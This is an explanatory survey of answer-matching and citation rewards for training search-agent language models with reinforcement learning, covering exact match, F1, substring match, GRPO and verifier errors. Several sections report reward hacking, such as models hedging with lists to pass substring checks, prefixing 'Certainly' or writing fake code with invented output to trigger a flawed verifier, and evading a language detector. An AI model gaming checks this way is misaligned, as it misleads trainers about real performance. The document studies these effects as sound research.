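# Limits of exact-match and citation rewards in reinforcement learning for open-domain question answering

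## How answer-matching and citation rewards train a question-answering model

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions without being given a passage that contains the answer. In reading comprehension, by contrast, the system receives the relevant paragraph with the question and only has to find the right words in it. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) used English Wikipedia, with more than five million articles, as the only source. Their program worked in two fixed steps. A search component picked five articles by word statistics, and a neural network then marked the stretch of text most likely to be the answer. One of their training questions asks which U.S. state has the motto "Live Free or Die". The answer, New Hampshire, is short enough for a program to compare with a stored answer, and most later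 training methods depend on this kind of comparison.

Newer systems replace the fixed steps with a search agent, a language model that decides what to search for and when to stop. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe that many later studies copy or modify. The model writes out some reasoning and, if it lacks a fact, writes a search query between two markers. When the surrounding program detects the closing marker, it pauses the model, runs the query and pastes the retrieved passages into the text. The model then continues, and can either search again or write a final answer between another pair of markers. The attempt ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a cap on the number of actions. One complete attempt, including the searches and answer, is called a rollout.

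The alternation matters for questions that join several facts. A question in the MuSiQue benchmark asks for the capital of the county that contains Hickory Grove Estates, Mississippi. The model has to search for the county and read the result before it can write a query for the capital.

Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by scoring its attempts. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program samples from these probabilities to generate each attempt, called a rollout, and a reward function scores it. An update then changes the model's parameters to make token sequences with good scores more probable and those with poor scores less probable. The model gets no examples of correct searches. In Search-R1, the reward depends only on the final answer. The update skips the retrieved passages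 because the model did not write them and should not learn to imitate them.

### Scoring an answer

Each training question comes with one or more reference answers, which the training program treats as correct. The strictest way to use them is exact match, which gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer equals a reference answer after the program removes differences of case, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. The measure comes from the reading-comprehension benchmark *SQuAD* (2016), which used it to grade systems, not to train them. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's, only 77.0 percent matched exactly. Most mismatches came from an inessential phrase, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" where someone else had written "monsoon trough".

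*SQuAD* paired exact match with a softer measure, word-overlap F1. Let *P* be the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and *R* the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a question has several reference answers, the program uses the highest score. A wordy answer lowers *P* and an incomplete one lowers *R*, so the reward falls gradually, whereas exact match drops to 0. People scored 86.8 percent on this measure.

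Substring match, which some papers call cover exact match, is even looser. It gives a score of 1 if a reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) used it as a lenient check when evaluating their models.

A citation reward instead gives the model credit for statements that the cited or retrieved sources support. It can work without a reference answer, as in the search-agent experiment in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026).

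Designers have reasons to compare answers as strings rather than have a language model read both, even though string comparison looks crude. Jin and colleagues avoided learned reward models because they take more compute and because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025), which rewards an agent for naming the right entities in its reasoning, also compares exact strings. The comparison takes almost no compute and is harder to exploit by reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. But these entities are short, definite strings with little ambiguity, and the case for matching strings weakens as answers become longer, less definite or more ambiguous.

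### From scores to an update

A raw score of 1 or 0 does not yet determine how far to push the model. Most of the training runs in this literature settle that with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The program samples a group of *G* rollouts for the same question and scores each one. It then computes an advantage for rollout *i* by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

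$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of a rollout's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. In its simplest form, the update multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability and sums the results over the group. Practical versions also limit the size of each step, and many penalise drift from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. Search agents often train on far smaller groups, and Jayadas and colleagues used groups of five in their experiments.

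Every part of a rollout receives the same advantage, so if an agent repeats a useless query and then answers correctly, the update reinforces the query along with the answer. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that a three-billion-parameter agent trained on exact match alone skipped the search, repeated a query or issued a malformed one in 23.36 percent of its rollouts.

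When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the formula also gives each one an advantage of zero, because each reward equals the mean. (The standard deviation is zero as well, so programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The question then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. In a group with more varied rewards, any two rollouts with equal rewards still get equal advantages, however much they differ in quality.

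Under exact match, groups in which no rollout earns a reward can be very common early in training. In the runs by Jayadas and colleagues, which used a model with 0.8 billion parameters, between 4.5 and 4.8 percent of rollouts matched a reference exactly at the first measurement. If every question gave a 5 percent chance of a match, about 77 percent of groups of five (0.95 to the fifth power) would contain no match. Real questions vary in difficulty, which raises that share. Jayadas and colleagues propose the resulting loss of training signal as the reason exact match worked poorly for their small model, but they did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

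Some training programs drop groups whose answers are all scored correct or all scored incorrect. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This filtering saves computation but recovers no information. If exact match gives a score of 0 to three good answers in a group where the rest are bad, the filter discards them all.

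### One question, four answers

Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and the reference answer is "Paris". Four rollouts answer "Paris", "Paris, France", "the city of Paris" and "London". A person would accept the first three, and so would many model graders. For example, the grader instructions in *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026) count "Paris, the capital of France" as a match for "Paris". The three string rules score the group as follows.

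| Answer | Exact match | Advantage | Word-overlap F1 | Advantage | Substring match | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.27 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Paris, France | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | +0.35 | 1 | +0.58 |
| the city of Paris | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.12 | 1 | +0.58 |
| London | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.50 | 0 | −1.73 |

For exact match, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the update discourages two correct answers exactly as strongly as it discourages "London". *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when computing the standard deviation. That would give +1.5 for the answer that matches and −0.5 for each of the others, so the update would still discourage "Paris, France" as strongly as "London".

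The policy can learn from this group to write the bare name. This does little harm when the answer is one word, and the prompt in Search-R1 already asks for an answer without detailed explanation. But exact match now measures wording as well as knowledge, and one can change without the other. In one of the training runs in *SanSi* (2026), the reward did not favour short answers. The share of answers that a grader accepted barely changed, from 37.0 percent before training to 37.5 percent after, but exact match fell from 32.5 to 9.6 because the model had learned to write answers about twice as long.

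Word-overlap F1 gives each of the four answers a different score. "Paris, France" has *P* = 1/2 and *R* = 1, so it scores 0.67. The program drops the article from "the city of Paris", so one of the three remaining words matches and the score is 0.5. This is just under the group's mean of 0.54, so the answer gets a slightly negative advantage even though it is right. The advantage also depends on the other answers in the group. If a second "London" replaced "Paris, France", the mean would fall to 0.375 and the advantage of "the city of Paris" would be about +0.30.

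However, partial credit for matching words can also reward wrong answers. "Paris, Texas" has one matching word out of two, so it also scores 0.67. If it replaced "Paris, France" in the group, it would earn the same +0.35, while the correct "the city of Paris" would still earn −0.12. Wan and colleagues collected real cases of this kind. A model that gave a director's birthday as June 16, 1909 scored 0.67 against the reference June 16, 1911, because two of the three words matched. Correct answers can also score 0, as "Second" did when the reference was "2".

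Substring match does best on the original four answers, giving the three correct ones equal rewards and "London" a heavy penalty. But it also accepts "Paris, Texas" and, worse, "London or Paris", which doesn't choose between the two cities. A model could even list every European capital and earn full reward on any question whose reference is one of them. Word overlap lowers the score for extra words, but it still gives "London or Paris" 0.5, the same as "the city of Paris".

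### When the check is wrong

A verifier is any program or model that decides whether a response earns the reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, a false negative is a good answer that gets 0, and a false positive is a bad answer that gets 1. The false negative rate is the probability that a good answer gets 0, and the false positive rate is the probability that a bad answer gets 1.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what these rates do to GRPO. A good answer earns 1 minus the false negative rate on average. A bad answer earns the false positive rate. The difference between the two is what training has to work with:

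$$J = 1 - \text{FN} - \text{FP}$$

where FN and FP stand for the two rates. A perfect verifier has *J* = 1, and one that hands out rewards without regard to correctness has *J* = 0. Subtracting the group mean cancels whatever good and bad answers earn in common, so only this difference survives. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, and the gap between the average advantage of good answers and that of bad ones becomes *J*/σ.

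If a verifier wrongly rejects 30 percent of good answers and wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad ones, good answers earn 0.7 on average and bad ones 0.1, so the difference, *J*, is 0.6. If half of all answers are good, the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is 0.49, and the gap in advantage between good and bad answers is about 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. The update points in the same direction but is about three fifths as large.

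When *J* is positive, errors slow learning without changing its direction. When *J* is zero, learning stops, and when it is negative, the policy learns to prefer bad answers. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python programming problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, and performance on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of *J*. They also predict that, with unlimited training, any positive *J* eventually leads to the same accuracy as clean rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that random errors also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or drift from the starting model is penalized. It also notes that false negatives and false positives are not quite interchangeable. At the same *J* of 0.3, the programming model scored 16.0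 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

The derivation assumes that errors are random, so that every good answer has the same chance of rejection regardless of wording, and every bad answer the same chance of acceptance. String rules break this assumption because their errors depend on wording. In the Paris group, exact match rejected two of the three good answers and accepted no bad one, so *J* is 1/3. The formula still gives the correct gap in advantage, since the good answers average +0.19 and "London" has −0.58, a difference of 0.77, which is 1/3 divided by 0.43. On average the update favours Paris over London, but it encourages only one phrasing of the correct answer, and it will encourage the same phrasing again on the next question.

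Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a verifier error systematic when it depends on the question and the response, for example on a keyword or a format. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones, so the rates of systematic errors change during training. To observe this, they trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the correct answer, and introduced specific faults into the verifier.

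Models could recover from systematic false negatives, even extreme ones. When one verifier rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. An OLMo model got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words into its responses. Both lost time before they recovered. This kind of recovery requires an acceptable form of answer that the policy can find. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions, training on that class gets no useful signal. A question-answering model can learn to write "Paris" instead of "Paris, France", but if a question has two correct answers and the reference answers include only one, rewording the other will not get it accepted.

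Systematic false positives did more damage. One deliberately flawed verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true sum. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, and learning stalled because almost every rollout in a group earned the same reward of 1. Another verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its responses with it and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy plateaued at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean verifier. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation code followed by invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

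Egashira and colleagues attribute the contrast to how often the behaviour associated with the trigger appears before training, and whether that behaviour tends to occur with right or wrong answers. The verifier's error rate before training does not reliably predict the outcome. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true sum made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse outcome.

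The direction of the error is fairly predictable for string rules. Gupta and Joshi find that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which is the less harmful error in these experiments. Substring match is more prone to false positives because it accepts answers like "London or Paris" when only one of the cities is correct. Any model that can write a list can trigger this error, but whether a given policy will find it depends on how often it hedges to begin with.

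Training on such rewards can therefore go wrong in three ways. The verifier can reject a good answer, as exact match rejects "Paris, France", or reward a bad one, as substring match rewards "London or Paris". It can also give the same score to responses of unequal quality, even when it makes no error. For example, two rollouts may both answer "Paris", one after a search that found the host city and the other after a guess. Exact match correctly gives each a 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage and reinforces the guess as much as the search. A citation reward can likewise give the same score to a response whose supported sentences answer the question and one whose equally well-supported sentences are irrelevant.

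## How often exact match rejects a correct answer

To measure how often exact match rejects correct answers, someone has to read the rejected answers and decide which were right. Researchers report the result either as the share of correct answers that were rejected (the false negative rate) or as the share of rejections that were mistaken. These numbers can differ widely for the same answers. Suppose a model gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and exact match rejects 8 of the correct answers and all 20 of the wrong ones. The false negative rate is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent, but 8 of the 28 rejections, or 29 percent, are mistakes. The share of mistaken rejections tends to rise as a model improves, even if exact match stays equally reliable, because the model gives fewer wrong answers.

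The main human studies of question answering date from 2022 and 2023. The systems they tested are now obsolete, but the matching rules are still used as training rewards.

### Defining an equivalent answer

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, first defined when an answer can replace the reference answer. Given the question and the source passage, the new answer must contain all the relevant information in the reference, without adding anything misleading or too much superfluous detail.

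Swapping an answer with its reference can change whether the answer is acceptable. One question asks which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency, and the reference is "HIV/AIDS". Raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", which adds useful information. If the longer answer were the reference, "HIV/AIDS" would omit relevant information. Exact match and word-overlap F1 cannot capture this difference because they give the same score when the two are swapped.

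Bulian and colleagues ran three systems on the SQuAD development set, removed every answer that matched a reference, and paired each remaining answer with each reference for its question. They also collected unmatched answers to the training questions. For each pair, a rater saw the question, the Wikipedia passage, the reference and the system's answer, and first decided whether the answer was completely different from the reference. If it was not, the rater decided whether it would give the person asking at least the same information, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Raters who said no then answered two more questions, about what the answer had left out and what it had added. The raters gave 23,260 ratings of 17,655 pairs. Where several people rated the same pair, they all agreed in more than 88 percent of cases.

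Raters judged 55 percent of the pairs equivalent. The effect on each system's accuracy is easier to interpret than that figure, which counts some answers several times, once for each reference. The table gives scores in percent. The exact-match and human columns use all available references, up to six per question and three on average.

| System | Exact match | F1, one reference | F1, all references | Human rating |
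|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 73.3 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 86.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 87.3 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

These scores imply that exact match rejected about 14 percent of the correct answers from BiDAF, the weakest system, and 7 percent of those from Luke, the strongest. But about 68 percent of Luke's rejected answers were correct, compared with 41 percent of BiDAF's, because Luke made fewer real errors.

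Extra references closed most of the gap between F1 and the human ratings. F1 was 9 to 10 points below the ratings for all three systems with one reference per question, and about 2 points below with all the references. Bulian and colleagues did not report exact match with a single reference, but extra references can raise exact match more than F1 because it gives no partial credit.

SQuAD is also an easy case for string matching. Systems copied their answers from the same passage the reference writers had read, which limited how much the wording could vary.

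### Open-domain answers from language models

A language model that writes its own answer has no such constraint. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of questions people had typed into Google. They collected answers from ten systems that retrieve passages and from InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, which answered from memory in two settings. The twelve sets contained 1,490 distinct answers.

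Two of the researchers judged every answer without knowing whether it was a reference answer or which system had written it. They could search the web for evidence. They disagreed on 202 answers, or 13.6 percent, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or had an answer that changes over time. A third person settled the disagreements.

When InstructGPT received only the question, its accuracy was 12.6 percent by exact match and 71.4 percent by human judgment. Exact match therefore rejected about 82 percent of its correct answers. In this setting, InstructGPT tended to write long statements, which almost never match a short reference answer exactly.

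In the other setting, the prompt included 64 sample questions with their answers. Exact match rose 21 points to 33.9 percent, while human-judged accuracy rose 4 points to 75.8 percent, so most of the gain in exact match came from answering in the benchmark's style. Reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward can raise scores in the same way. A search agent whose prompt already asks for a bare answer, as in Search-R1, should start with a much lower false negative rate than InstructGPT's 82 percent.

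The retrieval systems wrote shorter answers, and exact match underestimated their accuracy by less. EMDR² had the highest exact-match accuracy, at 53.2 percent, but scored 73.1 percent under human judgment, so exact match had rejected about 27 percent of its correct answers. InstructGPT with the sample answers ranked first under human judgment. Across all twelve sets of results, accuracy was on average 24 points higher under human judgment than under exact match. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

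Substring match should avoid the problem of long answers because it ignores the text around the reference answer. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested it on a larger sample: 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from the quiz benchmark TriviaQA. They applied exact match to one retrieval system and substring match to four language-model systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-4, and then judged the answers by hand.

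String matching still scored every system too low. On Natural Questions, the shortfall ranged from 9.7 points for the retrieval system to 17.0 for GPT-4, which scored 61.8 percent by substring match and 78.8 percent by human judgment. Even substring matching, which is looser than exact match, rejected more than a fifth of GPT-4's correct answers. On TriviaQA, the shortfall was about 8 points for every system.

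These gaps are smaller than InstructGPT's partly because the studies selected questions and graded answers differently. Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time and questions with badly flawed references. If a remaining reference contained a factual error, they still graded answers against it. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted correct answers even when the reference was wrong.

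### Why correct answers fail to match

Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected by the reason for the rejection. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) instead adapted the rules that human quiz contests use to judge answers. It drew on the guidelines of National Academic Quiz Tournaments, an American organiser of school and college contests, and those of the television show *Jeopardy!* Examples from these studies illustrate the main causes.

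| Cause | Question | Reference | Rejected answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*? | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Maria Mulgrew | Li and colleagues |
| Level of detail | What year did World War II end? | Sep 2, 1945 | 1945 | Li and colleagues |
| Format | When did the game *Amnesia* come out? | 8 September 2010 | September 8, 2010 | Wang and colleagues |
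| Extra words | When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? | 1995 | Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 | Kamalloo and colleagues |
| Incomplete reference | What was Beijing previously called? | Peking | Jicheng | Kamalloo and colleagues |
| Outdated reference | When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | Li and colleagues |
| Wrong reference | What is the largest ethnic group in Mexico? | K'iche | Mestizos | Kamalloo and colleagues |

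Of the 493 answers, 50.3 percent had the same meaning as the reference in different words. This group includes aliases, full sentences that contain the reference, and small additions such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens". It also includes mismatches that the clean-up step can cause, such as when removing the punctuation from "s-block" gives "sblock", which doesn't match "s block". Another 20.6 percent came from questions with a list of acceptable answers, 15.0 percent from differences in the level of detail, and 14 percent from ambiguous questions or wrong references.

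During training, a policy can learn to leave out extra words and to write dates in the order the references use. Aliases and levels of detail are harder because the policy has to guess which version the reference uses, although it may learn that references tend to use the common name. About a third of the rejections in this sample came from list questions, ambiguous questions and wrong references, where rewording the answer usually does not help. At least the list questions need a reward that allows several distinct answers.

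Longer reference lists fix only part of this. When Li and colleagues reran exact match using Wikipedia aliases for both the references and the answers, GPT-3.5's score rose from 24.4 to 26.0 percent on NQ-Open and from 33.0 to 36.6 percent on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that join several facts. Kamalloo and colleagues tried an older benchmark whose references are search patterns that allow for variations in wording. Accuracy was still 9.9 points higher on average when people judged the answers than when the answers were matched against the patterns.

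Better string rules have a different problem, because whether a missing detail matters depends on the question and can't be judged from the answer and the reference alone. For example, "1945" fully answers a question about the year, even if the reference is "Sep 2, 1945". But the quiz rules reject "Europe" as the location of the Eiffel Tower if the reference is "France".

Li and colleagues also report that about 90 percent of 250 answers they annotated were correct even though exact match had rejected them. In 52.4 percent of the cases, the answer contained additional correct information. They chose the 250 answers from those on which different versions of their automatic graders disagreed, so the 90 percent is not an estimate of how often exact match fails in ordinary use.

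### Rule checkers in mathematics and science

More recent measurements come mostly from mathematics, where training programs use rule checkers that go beyond exact match. Some recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, or that two formulas are equivalent. Gupta and Joshi report in their October 2026 survey that rule checkers accept on average 86 to 93 percent of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58 percent in general science. They also cite an audit in which 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. None of these figures comes from open-domain question answering.

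The acceptance rates come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, generated responses with several models, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000 examples, GPT-4o's judgments closely matched those of human annotators. They then tested three widely used rule checkers on one strong model's responses. They measured each checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepts; the correct answers it rejects are false negatives.

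The simplest checker, which relies mainly on string matching, had an average recall of 0.86 across the four sets, and the best had 0.93. Typical errors were rejecting "45°" when the reference was π/4, and rejecting a formula written out in full when the reference used a standard symbol for it. Recall was lower on harder problems and fell as the models generating the responses became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only advanced models can solve and whose answers the rules handle badly.

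The science figures come from WebInstruct-Verified, a more varied question set that includes physics and finance. The string-based checker had a recall of 0.35 there, and the other two had 0.47 and 0.58. These answers are less uniform than mathematical ones, which makes them more like a search agent's answers, but recall could still differ on questions about people, places and dates.

The 38.5 percent figure comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and concerns only mathematics. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a properly marked final answer but failed a rule checker. Two language models then reviewed these responses, and those that both models accepted were counted as correct. That left 87,000 mistaken rejections. Of 200 of these responses checked by hand, 199 were correct. The most common cause was ordinary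 language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation.

The 38.5 percent is a share of the checker's rejections, not of all correct answers. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all the others, it rejected about 10 percent of the correct responses. This rough estimate agrees with the false negative rates of 7 to 14 percent that Huang and colleagues measured in mathematics.

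To measure how these errors affect training, Xu and colleagues also trained two seven-billion-parameter models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems, using groups of eight rollouts, and compared the checker's decisions with those of language models. Early in training, the checker marked every rollout wrong for about 50 percent of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35 percent. The checker's mistakes therefore removed the learning signal from about 15 percent of the problems. Jayadas and colleagues suspected the same kind of loss in their small search agent. By the end of training, about half of the problems had produced at least one correct rollout that the checker rejected.

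Correcting these errors raised the trained models' accuracy by a few points. Xu and colleagues added a small language model that reviews only the responses the rules reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy from 51.8 to 54.5 percent and made each training step 6 percent longer. Huang and colleagues tried a similar combination, which raised average accuracy in mathematics from 55.0 to 57.3 percent and increased training time by 25.7 percent. Accuracy rose more on a science benchmark, by 3.6 points, which fits the finding that the rules reject a larger share of correct answers in science.

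Checkers reject some correct answers because of trivial formatting differences. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same rewritten reference answers, all certified as equivalent to the originals. One configuration accepted 53.8 percent of them and another accepted 95.2 percent. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle. The false negative rate therefore depends on the checker and its settings, and readers can't determine it from knowing only that a paper used rule-based rewards.

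### The case for matching strings

String matching and other rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. In tests by Huang and colleagues, at least 99 percent of the answers the rules accepted in mathematics were correct, as were at least 98 percent in science. Gupta and Joshi mention an exception, a checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. But if a checker accepts almost no wrong answers, *J* is close to the checker's recall. Even at a recall of 0.35, *J* stays positive, so training still favours correct answers on average.

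The 2023 results for substring match on factual questions are similar. Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that substring match wrongly accepted at most about 2 percent of any system's answers. This can happen when a response mentions the reference answer but denies that it is correct. However, these systems were not trained on substring rewards, so the low rate is weak evidence about a policy that has learned to list several candidates.

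Matching strings is also fast. Li and colleagues timed several methods on 10,210 answers. Exact match took 2 seconds, while a small neural classifier based on the language model BERT took 10 minutes on a graphics processor and 98 minutes without one. The difference adds up in reinforcement learning, where the program scores every rollout.

A further argument for string matching is that it avoids the biases of model judges. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* that this makes it the more accurate measure. They scored five reasoning models on TriviaQA, which lists many aliases for each answer and so reduces the need to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing. They had each model restate its final answer briefly and then looked for a string match. In a human check of 100 answers from Qwen3-32B, string matching accepted 65, all of them correct,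 and rejected 10 other correct answers. When Qwen3-32B itself acted as the judge, it rejected 43 correct answers in a separate sample of 100, while another judge leaned heavily toward accepting answers.

Jo and colleagues' own results weaken the general claim. As a judge, Qwen3-32B accepted only 3.1 percent of its own answers, but two smaller models from the same family accepted about 49 percent of them, fairly close to the 55.3 percent that string matching accepted. The 3.1 percent figure may therefore reflect a faulty set-up rather than a bias that judges share. The comparison also depends on having a short answer to match. The string-match score fell to 42.7 percent when the researchers extracted the answer directly from Qwen3-32B's reasoning instead of asking for a restatement.

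The argument is strongest for questions like those in TriviaQA, which usually have one answer with several known names. A training set with one reference per question lacks the other names. Even a long list of aliases for "Peking" would not include "Jicheng", which is an earlier name for the city rather than another spelling of "Peking".

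## Search-R1 and its successors: exact match, word overlap or substring match

A reward that rejects many correct answers can still train a good model, as long as it favours correct answers on average. To test whether a more lenient reward trains a better model, researchers have to change only the reward. Several groups did this with search agents similar to Search-R1, and their results conflict.

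### What exact match achieved in Search-R1

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and got three passages for each query. Exact match on the final answer was the only reward. Jin and colleagues left out the usual reward for following the required format because the models already followed it reliably. If a model wrote neither a valid query nor an answer, the program inserted a sentence saying that the action was incorrect, and the model could try again. An attempt that ended without an answer earned 0, the same as a wrong answer.

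Their default algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from the text so far. An attempt that earns more reward than the value model predicted gets a positive advantage. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same question.

The best seven-billion-parameter model averaged an exact-match score of 0.431 on seven benchmarks. An untrained model of the same size scored 0.304 with passages retrieved once and added to its prompt. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without a search engine scored 0.276.

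The average fell from 0.431 to 0.343 when Jin and colleagues included the retrieved text in the update.

During the first 100 training steps, the responses became much shorter as the model dropped filler words. After that, it searched more often and the reward rose substantially. An exact-match reward can therefore teach a model to search even though it doesn't score the searches. Jin and colleagues did not compare it with another answer reward, so their result doesn't show that exact match is the best choice.

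Search-R1 also compared two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps. Three of the four starting models still had a benchmark average about 0.01 higher with GRPO, while the fourth averaged 0.350 with GRPO and 0.431 with PPO. Changing the algorithm can therefore move the score by as much as any change of reward in the later experiments.

### Word overlap at three and seven billion parameters

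An early comparison of rewards came with R1-Searcher, a search agent from March 2025. Training on word-overlap F1 gave results up to 52.6 percent better than training on exact match. Jayadas and colleagues describe the comparison as a side experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model and a single random seed. The seed determines the order of the training questions and the random choices during sampling, so with only one it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from chance.

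*ReSearch* (2025) introduced another search agent in the same month and trained it using GRPO with a reward based on F1. By early 2026, F1 had become close to standard for such agents. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was justified. They copied Search-R1's training questions, search engine and general procedure, but shortened the prompt so that it no longer told the model to write out its reasoning before each action. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with PPO for 600 steps. The table gives the average scores on seven benchmarks.

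| Reward in training | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training on plain F1 gave lower scores than training on exact match, even when the models were evaluated by F1. The difference was small for the three-billion-parameter model and about 0.03 for the larger one. However, the larger model did better with F1 training on one benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it scored 0.392, against 0.360 with exact-match training.

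Xu and colleagues traced the problem to what they call answer avoidance. During training on F1, the overall score sometimes dropped sharply. At those points, the policy gave a final answer in a smaller share of attempts, but the answers it did give were about as accurate as before. A policy that never answered would score 0, so the model that scored 0.391 must still have answered many questions.

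Their explanation is that a missing answer earns the same 0 as a wrong one, so the policy can drift into not answering without a penalty. This is equally true of exact match. If anything, F1 should encourage answering more, since a wrong answer sometimes shares a word with the reference and earns partial credit. Under either reward, giving an answer never earns less than giving none. This explains why the reward fails to prevent answer avoidance, but not why avoidance appeared with F1 and not with exact match in this comparison.

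Xu and colleagues also saw training on exact match eventually collapse when they kept Search-R1's original prompt. The model filled its responses with repeated reasoning blocks and often failed to search or answer. In one example, when asked when the first Curious George book came out, the model found a passage that gave 1941 and wrote "1941" over and over in its reasoning without submitting it. The reference answer was 1939, so exact match would have given 1941 a score of 0 anyway.

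Shortly before this collapse, responses with more reasoning blocks tended to earn higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO wrongly credited the extra blocks for the reward. A correlation can't establish this, but the collapse shows that answer avoidance can occur without an F1 reward.

### Penalties for not searching and not answering

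Xu and colleagues repaired the F1 reward by adding two small penalties:

$$R = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An attempt that searches and gives a completely wrong answer still earns 0, but one that searches and gives no answer now earns −0.1. An attempt that neither searches nor answers earns −0.2. As a side effect, a correct answer from memory earns 0.9, even if the model had no need to search.

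The penalties ended the collapse and raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score to 0.429, slightly above the 0.422 it reached when trained with exact match. The smaller model improved more, from 0.297 with exact match to 0.321. But Xu and colleagues did not train a model on exact match with the same penalties, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from partial credit and how much from penalising missing answers.

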